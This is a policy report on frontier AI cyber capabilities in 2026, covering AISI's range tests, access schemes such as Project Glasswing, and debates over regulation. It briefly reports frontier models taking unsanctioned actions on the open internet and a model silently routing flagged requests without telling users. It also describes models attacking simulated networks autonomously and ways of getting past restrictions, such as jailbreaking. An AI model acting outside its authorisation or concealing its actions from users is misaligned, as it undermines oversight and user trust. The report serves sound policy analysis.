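# Frontier AI and Cybersecurity: What Governments and Think Tanks Can Do Now and Later

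## What AI can do in cyberattack and defence, and who in government responds

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computer systems, and the services that depend on them, from theft, disruption and takeover. During 2026, frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, became able to do much of this work and much of the work of breaking into systems. They can search software for flaws, write code to exploit them, and take over a simulated company network without human direction. A few years earlier, only a small number of skilled people could do these things.

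Private companies build these models and decide who may use them, and the leading ones are American. Governments run networks that attackers target, and they answer to the public when a hospital or a power grid fails. Their options include limiting access to the strongest models, testing models before release, collecting incident reports, paying for repairs and stronger defences, and working with other states.

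### How attack and defence proceed

All large software contains mistakes. A mistake that weakens security is a vulnerability, and a working way to use it is an exploit. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet patched. Attackers prize zero-days because defenders have no patch to install.

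The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a cyberattack as a series of stages in which the attacker studies possible targets, finds a weakness in one, prepares tools to exploit it and enters. Attackers can often enter without discovering anything new. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with a flaw in a public-facing application, a flaw in a remote-access service, a deceptive message to staff or misuse of a valid account.

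Attackers usually start by breaking into an ordinary machine or account of little value. From there they move through the network, gathering passwords and permissions, until they reach the data or controls they want. This middle stage is slow. Human operators can spend days or weeks on one campaign, much of that time looking for gaps and workable paths, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank.

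On the defensive side, someone finds a vulnerability and reports it to the software's maker, who writes and releases a patch. Every organisation that runs the software must then install the patch. The release also alerts attackers to the flaw, so the following days are dangerous for anyone who has not yet updated. IAPS points to hospitals and public utilities, which often cannot take systems offline for an update and leave some unpatched for months or years. If an organisation has a security team, the team also watches the network for signs of intrusion, isolates the machines that an attacker has reached and restores them.

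Attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw, which takes the same skill. Defenders also need the skills attackers use later, so they hire penetration testers to break into their own networks and find weaknesses. Few organisations can afford to do this often. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave several frontier models a cloud computing system to examine. One model found a chain of five steps that an ordinary user could have followed to reach other users' data. The search cost under £150 in model usage, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the path. Bengio and colleagues report that in the final of a US government competition for automated defence, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software, and some that nobody had planted.

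A developer therefore cannot easily remove the dangerous ability and keep the useful one. A request to find flaws in a piece of code looks the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker, and refusing all such requests would also deny help to defenders. Once a flaw is known, an attacker needs only one system that still has it, while defenders have to repair them all. To use AI for these repairs, defenders also have to trust it enough to let it alter systems that must keep running. Bengio and colleagues note that the lack of standard quality checks for AI tools slows their adoption in critical sectors, a constraint that attackers do not face.

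### The test record from April to December 2026

Most of the public evidence on what frontier models can do in an attack comes from AISI, which has tested them since 2023 with two kinds of exercise. One is a set of 95 separate tasks, at four levels of difficulty, in which the model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. The other is the cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model must link many steps into a complete attack.

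In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could automate parts of an attack but could not carry one out alone, because they lost track of long operations and failed to recover from simple errors. That judgment held for about two months, until the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, offering it only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a test of the model on "The Last Ones", a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On expert-level single tasks, which no model could complete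 before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

About three weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the same level. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, in AISI's comparison on expert tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% (somewhat below the figure in AISI's first report), GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step range in 2 of 10 attempts. The small differences between the two leading models mean little. It matters more for policy that a second company had the ability within a month, and that both models scored well above those released shortly before.

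AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. Mythos Preview could not finish it in April. In May, a newer version of the model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The Decoder observed that the strongest models had by then outgrown AISI's tests.

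The institute spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, called Zero Energy. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted weak route for the model to find. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate zones for office work, administration and research, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its design. The model was given only an objective, which was to gain administrator control of the research zone.

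AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models solved the cyber range in every run they completed, 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI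 had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

### What a range result means for a defended network

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than the network it imitates. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict cyber misuse in the models' public versions. A mistake in the range's settings also let the models reach internal services from the start, although they still had no login credentials. They therefore skipped much of the work of getting in, where many defences are concentrated. "The first thing you have to do is get into the network," Nick Polk, who heads federal cybersecurity at the White House budget office, said in May, according to MeriTalk. AISI plans to test starting positions both outside and inside the network in the next version.

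The systems also lacked the most recent security updates, and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it clashed with the simulation software. Zero Energy kept everything on its own premises, while most real organisations rely on cloud services. The largest gap is that the company had no security team or AI system to notice the intrusion and respond, so a model could act conspicuously without consequence.

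Experiments suggest that active defenders can greatly reduce an AI attacker's success. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran an AI attacker through several simulated networks, first undefended and then with AI agents that hardened the machines and responded to intrusions as they happened. Depending on the network, the attacker achieved 41% to 100% of its objectives without defenders and 0% to 55% with them. On two of the networks, one of 6 machines and one of 30, the best defensive arrangement cut its success from 100% to 0%.

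On a business network, the strongest defending model reduced the number of machines lost by 45%, but a smaller model lost 11 of 13, as many as with no defence. The smaller model failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. Most of the researchers work for firms that sell such tools and ranges, and the models date from early 2026. The study is good evidence that tests on ranges without defenders overstate what an attacker can do against a monitored network, but it gives no figure for a model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra.

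Stealth would matter most against a watchful defender, and it is where newer models have improved least. Irregular, an outside testing company, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved all the individual challenges in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It scored 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study of the models then available, found that they often entered decoy systems and left warning signs when defenders put them under pressure.

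Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This finding and AISI's result can both be right despite their apparent conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy ran without some protections that a careful organisation would use. The meaning matters because OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can either produce zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI believes its result supports this rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second criterion.

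The test may also understate the danger. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a skilled human attacker, and it expects that better supporting software or a larger budget would improve their results. Safeguards protect only against people who use a model through its developer. Many real networks are less well maintained than Zero Energy, with forgotten machines and old software that AISI's simulation left out. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

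Attacks outside the laboratory fit that reading. The centre has seen a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some have interrupted services or breached systems, but none used a new vulnerability. The attackers worked with common tools and cheap open models, or with access bought from illegal resellers. AI gave them speed and persistence at low cost. IAPS recounts that in early 2026 a single attacker reportedly used AI to help break into nine Mexican government organisations in under two months and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records. Organisations with exposed, outdated systems and no one monitoring them are thus already at risk from models weaker than those AISI tested in November. Nobody has yet published a test of the strongest models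 against a competent security team on a well-monitored network.

### The public bodies involved

In the United States the work falls to several agencies:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, collects foreign signals intelligence and protects classified government networks. Under Executive Order 14409 its director designates the "covered frontier models", those with advanced cyber abilities.
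- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure to defend themselves. It scans their systems for weaknesses and publishes a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use.
- CAISSI, the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, evaluates models in cooperation with their developers. Until the administration replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in 2026 its name was CAISI, and under that name it found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes.
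- The Treasury leads the federal government's work with banks and other financial firms on their security.
- The National Cyber Director heads a White House office that advises the president and coordinates cyber policy among the agencies.

Britain divides the work between two bodies. AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, studies the models and depends on developers' cooperation to access them before release. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations and helps them through serious attacks. In the year to August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of attacks and gave support in 337 cases, 80 of them nationally significant.

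In the European Union, the cybersecurity agency ENISA advises member states and supports cooperation among their national response teams. The European Commission's AI Office, not ENISA, regulates AI models.

Think tanks are research and advocacy bodies outside government, with no power to order anyone to act. They publish analyses, draft proposals, and brief officials and legislators. Their money may come from foundations, companies or governments. The IAPS analysis of Mythos, a typical think tank publication, explains a new model's abilities to policymakers and lists measures for Congress and the agencies.

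### Government steps, April to December 2026

- April: AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. On 15 April the British minister Liz Kendall told business leaders in an open letter to discuss cyber risk regularly at board level, as Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reported.
- June: A US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers in order to comply. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after researchers at the centre now called CAISSI had tested the safeguards, according to Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*.
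- August: The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on the most capable general-purpose models. In Britain the NCSC called for real-time oversight of frontier models after some had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet.
- October: The UK government promised to extend two pilot schemes that had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems, and to consider reporting rules for serious AI incidents, as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported.
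- November: On 3 November the NCSC warned Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The government also set aside £70 million for a centre to track vulnerabilities and £60 million to begin building a National Cyber Shield, as The News' *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years* reported.
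- December: On 1 December AISI published the Zero Energy results, and the NCSC advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

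## Whether to restrict the strongest models or spread them

Attack and repair draw on the same skill, so releasing a strong model helps both attackers and defenders, while restricting it to stop attackers also keeps it from most defenders. Policy writers have proposed two responses. Supporters of differential access want defenders to have earlier or fuller use of a model's cyber abilities than the general public. Supporters of wide access want as many people as possible to have the tools, and would focus on making systems harder to attack.

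The two camps disagree mostly about how long to restrict the strongest models and who should control the restrictions. Few writers in either camp would release everything at once or restrict the strongest models permanently.

### The case for differential access

Researchers at IAPS coined the term in 2025. Two of them, Ee and Kraprayoon, explain in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that "differential" refers to the gap between attackers and defenders, which they want to make as wide as possible. One way to widen it is to keep dangerous abilities from attackers. The other is to get defensive tools into use, which they think developers have neglected.

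Supporters of giving defenders early access argue that frontier models may soon find vulnerabilities faster than people can fix them. A software maker has to test each patch, because a bad update can crash systems, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did at airports in 2024. Organisations then have to test the patch again before installing it. If attackers and defenders got a model on the same day, attackers could exploit newly found flaws before they were patched. Early access lets defenders start repairs before attackers have the model.

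Ee and Kraprayoon compare this head start to a Covid-19 lockdown, which bought time to make and distribute vaccines. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker and too few elderly people took them, so a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended. Ee and Kraprayoon expect a similar outcome from restricting models if nobody uses the time to strengthen defences.

IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* sets out three approaches, which grow stricter as a model's abilities become more dangerous:

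- **Promote Access**, for lower-risk abilities. The developer opens the model to everyone and encourages defenders to adopt it, for example with discounts or technical help.
- **Manage Access**, for medium-risk abilities. The developer verifies its users and unlocks more for those it has better reason to trust.
- **Deny by Default**, for abilities that match those of a state's hackers. Only a few defenders may use the model. Its operator can still help others by telling them about flaws in their systems or by staging a realistic attack on their networks.

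To choose among these, the developer first measures what the model can do. IAPS suggests a seven-level scale, from no skill to the skill of a well-resourced state, and rates the model by its highest score in any area of cybersecurity. The developer then sets a goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source software. Next it looks for defenders who could meet that goal, and asks how safely each could use the model and how many people depend on that defender's systems. An operating system maker does well on both. Many people depend on a water utility, but it may lack the staff to use the model. Independent researchers may have the skill, but developers find it hard to vet thousands of individuals.

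In IAPS's illustration of Manage Access, an operating-system maker might get the model with few safeguards. A researcher could ask for an exploit that proves a flaw is real, but not for a plan to attack a particular target, and the public could ask for neither. IAPS gives no formula for turning a test score into an access rule, so the developer still has to judge how much danger is acceptable.

To support such a scheme, IAPS wants governments to test models, supply common methods of measurement, pay for defensive research, and publish guidance on access controls. It also wants them to reward developers who serve priority defenders, and to offer grants, training and direct services to local governments and infrastructure operators. In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt propose that the US government negotiate access agreements with developers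 that cover both current and future models, because officials see classified intelligence and know which essential services depend on which systems, while developers have little of this information. The government also owns software written for its own use, which only it can repair.

### Project Glasswing as a working example

The best-known scheme of this kind is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 12 launch members, including Anthropic itself. Among the others, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft run cloud services or make widely used software and devices. Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA make chips or network equipment, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. The other two members are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic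 admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Members could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic expected them to test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure individual devices and run penetration tests. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Members agreed to share lessons with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

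The choice of members reflects how many people their fixes can reach. When Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw, the update can protect everyone who installs it, including people who have never heard of the model. Ee and Kraprayoon note that IAPS proposed such a coalition in May 2025 and named Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as possible members.

The launch group left out most of the organisations that run essential services. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including more from power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity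 program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU agency ENISA were among those admitted. By the time of the expansion, the original members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. No company can pick that many by hand, and Anthropic has since made two changes to how it provides access. In August it began building the successor model, Mythos 5, into security products, so that customers receive the model's results but cannot instruct it. In October it opened applications for three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members to the highest.

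Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt support the programme but list several weaknesses in it and in OpenAI's equivalent. Many defenders lack the skill to turn a model into working protection. Hospitals and utilities cannot install every patch that faster discovery produces. Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so many defenders cannot afford to use it constantly. Each partner is also another place where an adversary could steal access. The August and October changes reach more defenders but do little about the cost or the shortage of skilled staff.

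### The case for wide access

Two think tank essays from June 2026 make the opposing case. The Stimson Center published *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, and Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who used to plan cyber policy at the Defense Department, wrote *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. Ferren gives his own views, since the Council takes no institutional positions. Both essays followed the June ban on foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, and both treat the ban as a warning.

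The Stimson Center's main concern is that if only selected organisations may use the best models, a few companies and US agencies will decide who benefits from them, and everyone else will have to accept the decision. It cites Fable 5, the public version of Mythos that Anthropic released on 9 June. The system passed requests flagged as possible attempts to copy the model's abilities to an older model without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later. The Center also worries that officials could use reviews and export controls to punish a company that displeases them, because the new federal measures followed a public quarrel over military use of Anthropic's models. It does not show that the quarrel motivated the measures, but officials would have the power to punish a company this way.

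Restricting a model also gives its developer power over other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted access to Mythos Preview. A security firm without the model may have to compete against one that has it.

Ferren draws a different argument from the history of computer security. Open-source projects let anyone read their code, and bug-bounty programmes pay outsiders to look for flaws. He thinks both practices make everyone safer, even though they reveal weaknesses. The Stimson Center applies this argument to AI models, suggesting that a large community of outside developers may notice faults that one company's staff would miss.

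This history only partly supports wide access. Researchers who find a serious flaw commonly keep the details private until the maker has a patch ready. Anthropic did this with many of the flaws Mythos Preview found, publishing only a cryptographic hash that will let it prove later what it knew. Sharing a program's code lets people help repair that program, but sharing a strong model also lets them attack everyone else's.

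The argument about small defenders is harder to answer, because every defender without good tools is a possible way in for attackers. Ferren would give AI tools to as many defenders as possible, and accepts that some attackers will get them too. He points to open-source projects and industrial control systems that few people test today.

OpenAI took a milder version of this position in April. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised access for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and reserved the most permissive model for those who passed further checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted these plans with the roughly 40 organisations it counted as having Mythos Preview. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and preferred identity checks and published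 criteria to hand-picked partners. In Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), an OpenAI policy official said that attackers can do real harm with mid-tier systems. The attacks that Britain's NCSC has seen since September support this claim. OpenAI has a commercial reason to prefer more customers, though Anthropic also earns money from the access it grants.

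Finally, supporters of wide access expect restrictions to fail soon. Ferren lists three ways around them: tricking a public model into ignoring its safeguards, getting into a restricted model without permission, and building an equivalent model. He writes that reports of the first two helped to prompt the June ban. The Stimson Center adds open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's control. It expects these to match Mythos within a year, and would rather see money and attention go to patching and stronger systems. As evidence that defence is being neglected, it cites the administration's proposal to cut CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027 while tightening control over models. The proposed cut shows that defence was a low priority, but it doesn't show that access controls caused the neglect, and Glasswing's restrictions came with money for repairs.

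### What each side concedes

The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind. It objects to restriction as a lasting policy and to the precedent it sets for companies with worse intentions. Ferren calls programmes like Glasswing "a strong start" and supports measures aimed at China, including tighter control of advanced chips. He would let developers and the government restrict some abilities if they decide together and apply consistent, public rules.

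Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that holding a model back delays its benefits and divides organisations into those that have it and those that do not. It also means that most outsiders cannot test a developer's claim that its model is too dangerous to release. Ee and Kraprayoon agree with the Stimson Center that open-weight models will keep improving whatever the leading developers do. Anthropic describes general release, with strong safeguards, as its goal.

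Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, accepts the restriction but objects that it was voluntary. *After Mythos* calls Glasswing responsible but warns that little would compel the next developer to show the same restraint. The group wants independent reviewers to examine such a model before its developer deploys it. Someone can therefore favour limits on a dangerous model and still share the Stimson Center's unease about leaving them to one company.

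### Problems that any tiered scheme must solve

Since both camps accept some limits, the detailed rules matter a good deal. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) is the fullest public example of such rules. It has three tiers, which have been in force since October. All three include the Mythos models, but they differ in how far they relax the cyber safeguards.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
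|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to incidents, studying malware, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

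OpenAI has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as code review and incident response. Daybreak Red covers advanced security tests and gives access to specialised cyber models, the newest of which requires additional approval.

A developer first has to decide who counts as a defender. Only the owner's permission separates a penetration tester from a criminal, so Anthropic requires in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A power company that wants to defend its network belongs in the lowest tier, even though it runs important systems. The highest tier is for teams with permission to attack such networks. Security firms are an awkward case because they work on other people's systems. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service they offer, while OpenAI forbids using Daybreak for customers and directs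 these firms to a partner programme.

It is easier to check an applicant's identity than their intentions. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live photograph, and asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm can instead show that it has existed for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for clients. These checks establish who the applicant is and what it has done before, but they cannot show what an approved employee will do later or whether a thief has taken over that employee's account.

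Developers therefore monitor how approved customers use the model. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. But a security team's requests may describe weaknesses the team has not yet fixed, and a store of such requests would attract attackers. Anthropic exempts some organisations and plans to let others keep the data on systems they control. Stricter monitoring makes misuse easier to catch, but it may drive away the defenders with the most sensitive systems.

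An account is little use to a hospital or utility with nobody free to use it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products meant for such organisations. A hospital's existing security software runs the model in the background and returns only a suggested patch or an alert, so nobody at the hospital can ask for an exploit. Under OpenAI's action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company would reach small infrastructure providers through security firms, industry bodies and programmes that CISA supports, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*.

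Someone still has to install the patch without interrupting care. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest publicly funding engineers to work inside such organisations. They also cite ARPA-H, a US health research agency that is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems, with simulated hospitals to test them on.

Volunteer maintainers of open-source software may be skilled but have no employer, accreditation or budget, even when thousands of products contain their code. Anthropic lets them apply as individuals, but only for Defense Access, and they need a paid plan. It also has a $35 million fund of usage credits for organisations that help maintainers. OpenAI lets individuals apply for Blue but not Red, and with Blue alone the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards. A lone maintainer can therefore get looser limits on Anthropic's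 Mythos models for defensive work, but ordinarily not on OpenAI's strongest model. In April, OpenAI had the more open policy.

The right to challenge a refusal is the least developed part of these schemes. Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days and keep any lower tier of access they already have. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI tells customers that a contract or purchase does not guarantee approval. Neither company's published access rules let applicants appeal to anyone outside the company.

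This matters because a security firm can lose business if it is refused, and both developers sell security products of their own. The US government also helps review every application for Specialized Access, so an applicant may not know whose objection it has to answer. Developers could meet much of the criticism without a new law by offering written reasons, a deadline and a reviewer with no commercial stake. They would need to word the reasons carefully, because a detailed explanation could help an impostor prepare a better application. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over this kind of work. Such a body could also hear appeals.

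### The factual questions between the two sides

Some of the disagreement is about values. A person who greatly fears concentrated power might accept more cyberattacks as the price of avoiding it. But the two sides also expect different things to happen, and evidence could settle much of that:

- How soon after a developer restricts a model do attackers get the same abilities from a rival, a theft or an open-weight model?
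- In that time, how many important flaws do trusted partners find, and how many of the patches reach the systems that need them?
- How much more damage could attackers do with the strongest models than with the tools they already have?
- How often do unauthorised people get past the identity checks and safeguards?
- How many flaws would the excluded defenders have found and repaired if they had been let in?

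## Cooperation, binding rules or stronger defences first

Developers currently make most of the important decisions before a model's release, including which tests to run, what to tell officials and when to give the public access. Governments can try to shape these decisions by agreement, or they can pass laws that bind developers. They can also put most of their effort into protecting the hospitals, utilities and companies that attackers target, reasoning that dangerous abilities will spread whatever the rules are. Each approach has serious supporters, and many proposals in Washington combine them.

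### Voluntary cooperation

In early May 2026 the White House came close to the opposite policy. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order that would require developers to prove a model safe before release, as drug makers do for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By the evening of the same day the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had backed away from it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, instead invites developers to show their strongest models to the government for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The law firm Ropes & Gray points to a clause under which nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance.

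The administration's argument rests heavily on competition with China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that companies can slow down voluntarily, while a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead. Trump added that the government already has ample criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Under the June order, the attorney general must also prioritise existing computer-crime laws against people who use AI to break into systems. This policy punishes attackers without restricting the companies that make the tools. Johnson's point about China is a strong argument against a moratorium, but a much weaker one against a test that takes a month.

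Bailey (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* that the FDA is a poor model for AI regulation. The FDA regulates stable, well-understood products, while AI systems change quickly and can behave differently in use than in testing. He thinks the government's main problem is that it has no reliable way to learn what new models can do, so it reacts to each one after the fact. He would start with early contact between developers and officials, classified where necessary, and have the intelligence agencies assess models in advance. He would also give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, more staff, technical depth and authority, and give CISA, the NSA and infrastructure operators the strongest cyber models sooner.

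This plan has a practical advantage over a licence. Bailey cites Mozilla's report that, using Mythos, its Firefox team fixed more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined. A regulator would have delayed those repairs if it had kept the model from everyone until it finished a review.

The administration extended the voluntary approach on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. It asks each company for internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. Eastland describes the endorsement of outside auditors as a change of position in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, since officials had distrusted the groups most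 likely to do the audits. The accord also suggests that turning these steps into law may make sense later.

Developers can still withdraw from any of this. The accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. A developer could also take part, receive a bad result and release the model anyway. OpenAI, however, said on 28 September that it had postponed its Astra 6.1 model because internal tests found it fell short of safety standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). But one decision, announced the day before the White House meeting, is weak evidence of what a company would do with a rival close behind it.

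The government can damage the relationship too. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Bailey thinks this is partly why Mythos caught officials off guard.

Supporters can reply that companies would find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request from Washington. Ropes & Gray expects that if most developers join, the framework will become a standard, and those who stay out will risk their reputations. The government also has stronger tools. The export-control directive that led Anthropic to disable two models came ten days after the June order, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. That directive gives developers another reason to cooperate.

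The reply is realistic, but accepting it means losing much of what made cooperation attractive. Under the June order, the test for a covered frontier model is classified, so a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies. Informal pressure also has no fixed limits, which adds to the Stimson Center's worry about political punishment. A statute could at least set out what a developer must do and where it can appeal. Bailey concedes that a new president can revoke an executive order, as Trump did with his predecessor's.

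### Binding duties on developers

A company that releases a dangerous model does not pay for most of the damage if someone uses it to attack a hospital, but it loses customers if it delays a release while a competitor goes ahead. These incentives are the basic reason for binding rules, and they apply even to a developer with good intentions. Outsiders also find it hard to check a developer's claims about its own model. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits, says in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful.

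Britain's AISI is one of the most capable public testers in the world, but it has few powers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, argued in July that AISI depends on companies' goodwill and has no link to a regulator that could act on its findings. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and step in when a model causes harm.

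The UK government's October announcement did not go that far. AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. Nuala Polo, who leads the Ada Lovelace Institute's UK policy work, told ITPro that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that the incident-reporting duty under consideration might apply only to operators of essential services harmed by an AI system, not to the company that built it. Her criticism is a fair reading of the announcement. Narayan holds that safety matters more than the choice of mechanism, and in August he had said he would look at compulsory testing if it became the right tool, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

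### Licensing, testing, disclosure and liability

People who argue about "regulating AI" often mean quite different laws. The main difference between them is who decides whether a model comes out.

| | What the developer must do | If the model looks dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Get permission before release | The model stays unreleased until the government agrees |
| Mandatory testing | Let officials or approved outsiders examine the model | The developer may still release it, unless another law lets someone stop it |
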